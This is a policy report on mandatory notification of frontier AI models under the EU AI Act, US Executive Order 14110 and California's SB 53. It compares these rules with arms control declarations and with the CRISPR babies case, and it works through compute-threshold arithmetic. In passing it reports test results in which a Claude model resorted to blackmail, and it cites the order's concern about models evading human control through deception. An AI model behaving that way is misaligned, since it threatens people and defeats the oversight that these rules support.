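# Mandatory notification of advanced AI models: the EU, US and California rules compared with arms control declarations

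## What AI developers announce and what a notification rule requires

An AI notification rule requires a company to tell a government body when it builds, or plans to build, an AI model above a certain scale. The European Union included such a rule in its AI Act, in force since August 2024. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed a federal one for a time, and California's law SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a document about each new frontier model and to report serious incidents to the state. Countries have accepted comparable duties in arms control for about a century, declaring chemical weapons, nuclear facilities, the tonnage of warships and the dates of missile launches to one another or to an international body.

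An AI model is the trained core of a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts while it processes text, images and other data. People outside the company see little of this work, and for most of the field's short commercial history they have learned how capable a model is when its developer chose to tell them.

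### What developers publish and what they leave out

AI developers usually announce a new model in a post on their own website, with a table of its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. These posts now serve many of the purposes that peer-reviewed papers used to serve. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2 per cent appeared in the posts of only one developer, and 38.5 per cent appeared in a single release. A reader who wants to compare two companies' models will often find no common test. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers pick benchmarks more for market positioning than for measurement. This leaves open whether the published scores are accurate.

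Developers announce models mostly for commercial reasons. Training a model is expensive, so they need customers to recover the cost and investors to fund the next one. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat model releases and the documents that come with them as advertising. Developers also announce models to attract good researchers, who like to join the company that leads the field, and because the people who run these companies like to lead it.

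Two Anthropic announcements from 2026 show how much developers' announcements vary. The launch post for Claude Opus 5, in July, ran to 2,821 words. In *AI's functional capability is created by marketing*, the blogger ianv counted 244 words from Anthropic and 410 from its customers on things the model could newly do, and complained that the post relied too heavily on benchmarks and graphs. This is one person's count, but anyone can repeat it. Anthropic presented the other model, Claude Mythos, as its most capable system for coding, but limited access to selected partners through Project Glasswing because, it said, the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws could help criminals. The restriction was also good publicity, whether or not Anthropic intended that. A legal commentary on Mondaq compares it with the staged access that EU guidance suggests for risky models.

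The same incentives explain most of the omissions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. Companies tended to publish evaluations of what their models can do, but disclosed least about the data and computing power used in training and about how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of that drop may come from the method, since Wan and colleagues changed the indicators, added new companies and had to gather the facts themselves for six developers. The new method does not easily explain why AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer with one of the better scores, published the computing power behind its model in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. The five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked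 in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big developers want to avoid an embarrassing score and gain nothing from a very good one.

Another gap in public information concerns models that a company has trained but not released. In August 2026 Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorised that Anthropic had already finished a successor, Mythos 2, and was using it to train Mythos 3. If Patel was right, the public heard about a major model in internal use through a guess. According to Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026), news accounts repeated the rumour, and around the same time an OpenAI employee's post about a different product led people to guess the release date of that company's next model, some of them using numerology.

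The third gap is failures, which developers may be reluctant to disclose because of bad publicity. In May 2025 Anthropic published unflattering test results for its model Claude Opus 4, including blackmail. Fortune (2025) suggested that the backlash could make other companies less forthcoming. There were already signs of reticence. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card (the document in which a developer reports its safety tests), saying that GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier" model. Google had published the equivalent document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. A 2026 review by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes responsible practice in the industry, found that there was more public information than ever on how people use AI, but that the public still had no way to know how often serious incidents happen.

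### A breach that its author announced

A case from biology shows what can happen when outsiders depend on an announcement. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA his team had edited when the girls were embryos. The team used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that helps HIV enter human cells. Such an edit passes to the children's descendants. Science News reported that scientists around the world had until then kept to a consensus that nobody should make a baby this way. When a colleague from Peking University asked him in public why he had secretly crossed a known red line, he did not answer.

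He Jiankui hired an American publicist, Ryan Ferrell, and the two planned to go public a month or two after a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong, with a scientific paper and an Associated Press exclusive on the same day. The plan failed because He Jiankui had also described the project in an official Chinese registry of clinical trials, without telling Ferrell. Antonio Regalado found the entry and used documents He Jiankui had put online himself to break the story on 25 November in MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018). Within hours, He Jiankui released his own account, with videos on YouTube.

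People outside the study could also have spoken up. Ferrell later listed about sixty who had known or suspected what was going on, including a Nobel laureate and at least one Chinese politician, according to Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019). Several objected in private. One Stanford doctor spent most of an hour explaining why the work was wrong, then assumed he had talked the young man out of it. The public still learned of the work through the registry. In *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) cited this silence as a reason to give such people somewhere to report.

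Voluntary disclosure is weak because it depends on people wanting credit for their work. He Jiankui did want credit, and the court that convicted him found that he had pursued fame and profit. A clinic that wanted to sell the same procedure discreetly would not have hired a publicist or filed a registry entry. People who disclose voluntarily also choose when to do it and which facts to release. He Jiankui recruited his first couples in June 2017 and told confidants of a pregnancy in April 2018, but the public learned of the project only after the twins were born, when nobody could undo it. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the births at the time, and *Chinese scientist linked to gene-edited babies sentenced to prison* (Moritsugu, 2019) reported that official confirmation of a third baby came only with the verdict in December 2019.

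The comparison with AI is imperfect, since a company that trains a powerful model usually breaks no rule by doing so. But the cases are similar in that an AI developer can profit from a model it uses only internally, and it then has less commercial reason, or none, to announce the model.

### The six parts of a notification rule

A notification is a report that a law requires a developer or state to send to a named authority when a defined event occurs. In the He Jiankui affair, the closest thing to a notification was the trial's registry entry, which appeared in November 2018, although other trial documents were dated as early as March 2017. The entry's defects are a fair guide to what a working notification rule must specify.

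1. The trigger is the event that creates the duty. For the gene-editing trial it might have been the first couple's consent, the first embryo transfer or the first birth. For an AI model it might be the start of training, the end of training, first use inside the company or public release. A rule with public release as its trigger never reaches a model that the developer keeps to itself.
2. The deadline fixes how long before or after the trigger the report is due. A deadline that falls before the event gives the authority a chance to respond to it. One that falls after gives it a record.
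3. The content is what the report must contain. At the thin end this is the bare fact that a model exists. At the thick end it includes test results, security measures and plans.
4. The recipient is the body that gets the report. It needs staff who can read what arrives and powers to do something about it. In the Chinese case the first person known to have acted on the registry entry was a reporter.
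5. The check is the means by which the recipient can discover that a report is false, or that one is missing. Missing reports are much the harder of the two, because there is no document to examine. The recipient needs independent detection: some way of learning of the event that does not depend on the party that caused it.
6. The penalty is what a false, late or missing report costs. The court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine without a licence. Townsend (2020), in *Human genome editing*, points out that the editing itself broke administrative rules and ethical norms but no civil or criminal statute then in force, so that a licensed doctor might have gone free.

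The parts of a notification rule depend on one another. A heavy fine for failing to report has little effect if officials can't detect the failure, and even perfect verification is of little use if the report isn't due until a year after the model has gone into use.

A duty to publish is easy to confuse with a duty to notify. Anyone can read a publication, so a developer will leave out trade secrets and anything that could help an attacker. A notification goes to officials, who can receive such details in confidence, but the public may then learn nothing from it. SB 53's transparency report is a publication, which a frontier developer must release when it deploys a new frontier model.

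Incident reporting has the same six parts as notification of a model, but the trigger is a failure rather than a planned step. A company knows in advance when it will start a training run, but it may learn of an accident or a break-in only days or months later, as happened with some of the AI agent break-ins of 2026. A deadline that runs from discovery therefore gives companies an incentive not to look very hard for incidents.

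Licensing goes further than announcements or notification rules because the company must wait for permission, which the authority can refuse. A notification rule lets the company carry on once it has filed its report. Legislators who want to know about models without taking responsibility for approving them have reason to prefer notification, and so do developers.

### Why the trigger is an amount of computing

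If developers decide which models are important enough to report, their own judgement can settle the matter, as it did when OpenAI judged that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The EU and US rules instead start from a quantity.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is different from computing speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which can perform about 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Multiplying that total by the number of chips gives the compute for a week of training. A compute threshold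 is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts because it has to plan how many chips it will use and for how long. It can discover the model's abilities only by testing, once training is under way or finished. Heim and Koessler compare training compute with the alternatives. Estimates of risk and tests of capability are better proxies for danger, but they are harder to produce and come too late for a first filter. The number of users is unknown until release.

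Compute has other advantages in their account. It is easy to calculate, and it rises with cost, so a threshold spares small firms. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which removes much of the reason to evade the rule. Outsiders can also verify compute in principle, because a company that rents out chips knows how much its customer has used without seeing the model. Verification is harder when the developer owns the data centre, as several of the largest do. Wan and colleagues also found that training compute is among the facts developers disclose least, so an authority could not simply look it up.

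The argument against a training-compute threshold is that it measures an input. Heim and Koessler concede that some models with high compute will be harmless and some with low compute dangerous. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate marker of risk over time. According to a 2024 estimate, refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while typically adding only about 1 per cent to the total. By late 2025, Wan and colleagues were describing a shift toward systems that use more compute while answering, which a count of training operations does not capture.

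Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should only identify which models regulators should look at, and that tests of the model should then determine what precautions the developer must take. An error at the first stage then results in some paperwork or a model that escapes notice. This seems a fair defence of using compute to trigger notification. It would be a poor argument for banning models based on compute, and they do not use it that way.

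Laws that use this design raise two questions. The first is whether reports required by statute can replace developers' voluntary announcements, since the announcements reach everybody and the reports may reach only a few officials. The second is how the AI rules compare with arms control declarations, which have required governments to report on weapons they had strong reasons to hide. Rival governments have sometimes had inspectors or satellites to check those declarations, and sometimes have had no way to check them.

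## The EU AI Act: notifying the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act requires providers of very large general-purpose AI models to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they train or plan to train one. A provider is anyone who develops such a model and places it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers.

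Article 51 of the Act defines the models covered, and Article 52 sets out the notification procedure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets both articles. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

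### Which models the duty covers

The Act's full name for the class is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. As a rough test, the Commission looks for training compute above 10^23 FLOP and an ability to generate text, speech, images or video. A weather model or a chess program is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it, because it does one narrow job.

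Systemic-risk models are the top tier of this group. Under the text in force, given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent in capabilities or impact.

When the Commission issued the guidelines, it had not yet specified how to measure high-impact capabilities, so classification depends mostly on the presumption in Article 51(2). A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having these capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. In the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, officials described 10^25 FLOP as an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced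 models and expected the class to change with the state of the art. The definition compares a model with the best models of its time, so a level of ability that qualifies a model one year may not be enough a few years later.

### When the notice is due and what it contains

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the requirement, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second condition matters more in practice because a developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts.

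Under the Commission's guidelines, before the large pre-training run starts, the provider estimates the total compute it will use. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities from a large body of data. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins. If it is below, the provider must monitor its compute use during and after training, and must notify the Commission if the total exceeds the threshold or is going to.

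The notice can be very short. The Commission asks for the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. Officials learn from the notice that a large model is coming and roughly how large it is, but not what it can do, what its developer intends to use it for, or how well the developer protects it. Providers of systemic-risk models have separate duties to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

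Article 52 does not require a provider to wait for an answer before it starts or continues training.

The Commission counts each pre-training run as one model. Anything the same provider later builds from that run, before or after release, is part of that model's "lifecycle". A company that sells several versions built on one run would therefore notify the Commission of only one model, so the number of notices may not match the number of public products.

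### What a provider has to count

Providers must count the compute used for the main training run, for later fine-tuning (further training to specialise or improve the model), and for generating artificial training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

The total excludes compute used for safety tests and for experiments that only inform the engineers. It also excludes compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, a technique for training one model to reproduce what another, usually larger, model has learned. Much of a distilled model's ability can therefore come from compute that is not counted in its own total.

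A provider may choose its own method of estimation, provided that in its best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. It must also document its assumptions. The simpler of the two methods in the guidelines multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, which is the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. The other method estimates compute from the model's design. For many large language models, the estimate is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

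### Two example runs

Suppose that the run lasts 90 days and that each chip sustains H × U = 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is about what an Nvidia H100 delivers at 40 per cent of the peak speed the Commission uses for that chip in its worked example.

Together, 20,000 chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 6.9 × 10^23 per day, so the run reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 14.5 days. With 100,000 chips, it takes about 2.9 days.

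| | 20,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per day | 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total after 90 days | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Run passes 10^25 FLOP | day 15 | day 3 |
| Run passes 10^26 FLOP | never | day 29 |
| Last day for notice if the developer makes its estimate 60 days before the start | 46 days before the start | 46 days before the start |
| Last day for notice if the developer makes its estimate on the eve of the run | day 14 | day 14 |

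The deadline is the same in both columns because it depends on when the developer knows the total, not on the size of the run. A developer that plans two months ahead must notify the Commission long before training begins. If the developer leaves the estimate until the evening before training, the smaller run is still just below 10^25 FLOP when the notice is due, while the larger run passed that threshold eleven days earlier and has used about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the notice period began only when a run crossed the threshold, the notice would be due on day 29 for the smaller run and day 17 for the larger.

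The developer of the larger run would report 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is also above the 10^26 line in the American rules. Given the 30 per cent margin, the true figure could be from about 2.2 to 4.0 × 10^26. Two significant figures suggest more precision than the estimate has, but this hardly matters for runs so far above the EU threshold.

This can matter near the threshold. Suppose a company plans to use the 20,000 chips for only 13 days. It estimates 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so it does not have to notify the Commission, although the true total could be as high as 1.2 × 10^25 with the estimate still within the permitted margin. If the engineers decide on day 10 to train for another week, the run will pass 10^25 on day 15, and the notice is due by day 24. The Commission could therefore learn of the model after the run has ended.

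### Arguing against the classification

A provider can argue in the notice that its model presents no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Act treats such cases as exceptional, and the provider carries the burden of proof.

The obvious argument for a provider contesting the classification is that its model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission expects the provider to support this with benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. It also strongly advises including details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, training techniques and data processing. Providers that contest the classification therefore disclose far more than those that accept it. Companies guard these details closely, so some may prefer to accept.

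Officials will not exclude a model on the grounds that its provider has added safeguards. They believe the risks remain, and they see the safeguards as part of how the provider meets its duty to reduce them.

A provider that challenges the classification still has all the duties that come with it, from the moment the model meets the condition and while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Article 52 sets no time limit for the Commission's decision. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft of the decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, or if the information behind the decision turns out to have been misleading or seriously incomplete.

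This arrangement removes one reason to file weak challenges, because a challenge does not delay a company's obligations as a systemic-risk provider. A company with a good case must also meet those obligations until the Commission agrees with it.

### Designation and the published list

The Commission can also put a model into the class without any notice from the provider, which the Act calls designation.

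If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model as required, the Commission can use this power to designate the model when it learns of it some other way. The provider's duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may also be fined.

The other use is for models that are as capable or as influential as those in the class, whatever their training compute. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the scientific panel of 60 independent experts that advises it. The criteria are in an annex to the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, a law firm's copy of the annex, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute. An explanatory passage in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, another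 law firm's copy of the Act, also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The duties for these models begin only when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. This is the article's most important paragraph for anyone outside the Commission, because the public learns nothing else from the procedure. The Commission must protect confidential information it obtains in supervision, and providers send their documents through a secure platform.

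In May 2026, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gave an email address for providers who needed to notify, but no list of models or count of notices. In late October 2026, the Commission's *Article 52* page linked to the guidelines but not to a list. The Commission may have published this information elsewhere, but a reader who starts from the legal text cannot find out which models are in the class or how many notices the Commission has received.

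### Fines and starting dates

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also request information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market.

Providers have had to comply with these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It expected companies that had already trained a systemic-risk model for later release, or were training or planning one, to notify it by 16 August 2025, two weeks after the duties took effect. A company that had still not notified the Commission when enforcement began became liable to a fine.

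Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this extension throughout a model's lifecycle, which it defines to include later development by the same provider. A new version of an old model could therefore qualify if the same provider built it from the same pre-training run.

The Commission also supports a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts published in July 2025. Providers can follow it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission may consider this when setting a fine. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Companies that do not follow the code can expect more questions.

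### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month, but published accounts disagree about the day. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in dealings with the AI Office, gives 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

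The earlier date is almost certainly right. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, dated Wednesday 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, so the first requests cannot have gone out on the following Saturday. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had explained the aim of the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than thirty companies.

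Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft by humans or by an AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. A larger group received questions on copyright. Virkkunen said these developers had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

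According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request can face a fine only after it also fails to answer a second request from the Commission. Mondaq adds that companies also risk fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

The Commission did not name the companies it wrote to. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* that the letters were simple requests for information and that the dialogue with all the companies was continuing. A request does not mean the Commission has found that a company broke the law. The headline of cash.ch's October article, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, named OpenAI and Anthropic. On 11 October, Arab48 still described the names as undisclosed. The Commission was then reviewing the replies, some of which came from Chinese companies.

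According to Mätzler, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about the duties specific to such models. The AI Office must therefore have had some idea of which providers were in that class, whether from notifications or its own enquiries, although there was no public list.

The Commission can make these requests only if it knows whom to ask. It has some other channels for finding developers that have not notified it. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the Commission had opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. None of these channels measures compute, and all of them depend on someone with inside knowledge, or at least a suspicion, choosing to come forward.

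### Whether 10^25 still picks out the right models

The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

Heim and Koessler concede that a fixed threshold also goes out of date. As developers use more compute, the threshold covers models that are no longer close to the frontier. The 100,000-chip run passes 10^25 when it is about 3 per cent complete, so a company could use far less compute than that run and still have to notify. As methods improve, some capable models will fall below the threshold. Raising it would fix the first problem but make the second worse.

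The Act deals reasonably with the first fault. A provider can say in its notice that its model is unremarkable, and the Commission has said it will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model is caught unnecessarily has to do some paperwork and meet the duties for models with systemic risk until the Commission decides.

The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but it must first find out about the model. According to the guidelines, until the Commission adopts further rules, a provider has to notify it only when a model meets the compute threshold or when the provider makes a very large modification to a model already classed as having systemic risk. A developer that reaches the frontier with 8 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, even if it knows exactly how capable its model is. This may not matter much for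 a publicly released model, since experts can test it and alert the Commission, but it matters more for a model that few outsiders can use.

Modifications are another weak point. As a rough rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model from the 20,000-chip run, that would take more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the notification threshold. Even refinements that greatly improve a model typically need only a small fraction of its training compute, so most will probably fall well short of a third. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its test and describes the rule as one for the future.

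The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) requires it to do so through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers in the original law, when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. It can also use them to add benchmarks and other indicators. Its Joint Research Centre (2025) coordinated a group of outside experts who studied how to classify models, and one of the group's six reports dealt with compute thresholds.

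The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the version of the Act that consolidates changes up to 27 July 2026, though the Commission's page on the obligations described it in May 2026 as "currently under review". LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, from an internal note that the news service MLex had seen, that reviewing the threshold was a priority for the year but work on the criteria for systemic risk was not. That order seems unfortunate, because a new threshold would mainly address models that the rule catches needlessly, while better criteria would help with the models it misses. Missing models is the more serious failure, since the rule is meant to tell the Commission about powerful ones.

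### Models that never reach the market

The other main objection is that a company that trains a very large model and keeps it in-house may not have to notify the Commission. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

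The Commission has narrowed this gap. Recital 97, in the Act's introductory explanation of its purpose, extends the rules to a company that builds its own model into its own product. In the guidelines, the Commission goes further and treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An insurer that trained a model and used it only in-house to decide claims would be covered.

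AI developers use their internal models for other kinds of work. If a model writes much of the code for a chatbot that Europeans use, the company could hardly claim that the work is unrelated to its product, but whether it is "essential" is debatable. A model whose only job is to help train its successor looks more like research and development. Mythos 2 is such a model if Dylan Patel's theory about it is right. The distillation rule complicates this further, because a company could keep a huge parent model for internal use, sell a smaller model distilled from it, and leave the parent's training compute out of the smaller model's total.

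Virkkunen has defended the Act by saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, Arab48 reported. This is true on the Commission's reading, in which the life cycle begins with the large pre-training run. But the rules apply only to providers, and when the guidelines discuss companies in the middle of training, they refer to those training a model "with a view to placing it on the market". The early deadline in Article 52 thus works well for a company that intends to sell its model in Europe, but a company with no such intention seems to have nothing to report, and the Commission has no direct way of checking what a company intends.

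The rule also doesn't apply to a model that its developer keeps out of the EU altogether. A developer that supplies a model to a company outside the EU can avoid responsibility by clearly excluding its use in the EU. If either developer later decides to release its model in the EU, the two weeks presumably begin with that decision, by which time the model may have been in use elsewhere for months.

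## US Executive Order 14110: reporting training runs to the Commerce Department

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, directing the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing very large models. The reporting duty depended on the training itself, whether or not a company meant to sell the model, while the EU's duty depends on a company's intention to put its model on the European market. An executive order is a president's instruction to government departments. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

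### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that work across many contexts and perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. As with the EU rule, a developer could not escape the definition by adding safeguards.

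These companies had to report on:

- current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights (the parameters that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

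The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that ran fewer of them had less to report.

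The order separately required any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

The order set interim thresholds for use until Commerce wrote its own. The reporting requirement for models applied above 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU figure. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order does not explain the lower figure, but models of this kind are usually much smaller than language models. A computing cluster had to be reported if its machines were in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

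A cluster at the hardware threshold is equivalent to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and, at full theoretical speed, needs about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. The larger of the two example runs for the EU rule would therefore have passed the model threshold on a cluster right at the hardware threshold, and the smaller would have met neither threshold.

Officials could compare the hardware reports with the model reports. If a company declared a very large cluster but no training run, Commerce could ask what the cluster was for. This check was stronger when the developer rented its machines, because the owner of the cluster then reported separately.

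### Foreign customers of American cloud providers

The order also directed Commerce to propose reporting rules within 90 days for US cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Providers would have had to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity, giving at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Until Commerce chose other criteria, a model counted if its training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the order's technical conditions.

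Because many cloud services are sold through resellers, providers would have had to cut off any foreign reseller that did not pass on the same reports. Commerce also had to propose rules on checking customers' identities and recording their names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses they used.

The cloud duty was the only part of section 4.2 under which somebody other than the developer would have reported a training run. It was the closest thing in the order to independent detection, but it covered only foreigners. An American company renting the same machines for the same run would have reported the run itself. The duty's legal basis, unlike that of the rest of the section, was the national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015 and the emergency economic powers that come with it.

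Commerce has since addressed rented computing again, through export controls. On 16 November 2026, it issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the rule requires a licence for certain shipments to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries including China. Licence applications may show officials who is renting the chips, but they are not reports of what the customer trains.

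### The Defense Production Act and the argument over it

The order based its reporting requirements for developers and cluster owners on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president act to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. Section 705 of the Act allows the president to obtain information from any person, by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise", when this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The power expressly includes studies of whether industry can support the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office in charge of export controls, uses this power to survey industries on matters such as supply chains, employment and production capacity.

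Critics thought the order stretched the Defense Production Act. The Act is about whether the country can produce what its defence needs, but section 4.2 required companies to report whether a commercial chatbot might help somebody make a biological weapon. To critics, that looked like safety regulation, which Congress had not passed for AI. Industry studies under the Act are also normally occasional, while the order required reports "on an ongoing basis". If the government can demand regular reports from any industry whose products a defence contractor might one day use, the critics' argument went, the Act has hardly any limit.

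The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the reporting requirement in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI models, and would need the most powerful ones to keep up with foreign competitors. The Defense Production Act treats the competitiveness of American industry as part of its ability to support defence.

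BIS gave a separate reason for each kind of question. It needed to know how many companies were building such models to judge whether the government should stimulate supply. It needed safety test results because an unreliable model in military equipment could kill people, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces relied on. It asked about dangerous capabilities because foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the same models, and the defence industry would have to be ready for that.

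This answer is convincing on the power to ask questions, since the Act covers "any person" and leaves much to the president's discretion, and section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to delay or forbid a model. It is less convincing on the purpose of the questions, because the argument about adversaries would justify questioning the maker of almost any dangerous product, and BIS did not say what limit it would apply. No court seems to have ruled on the dispute before the order ended.

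### The proposed rule of September 2024

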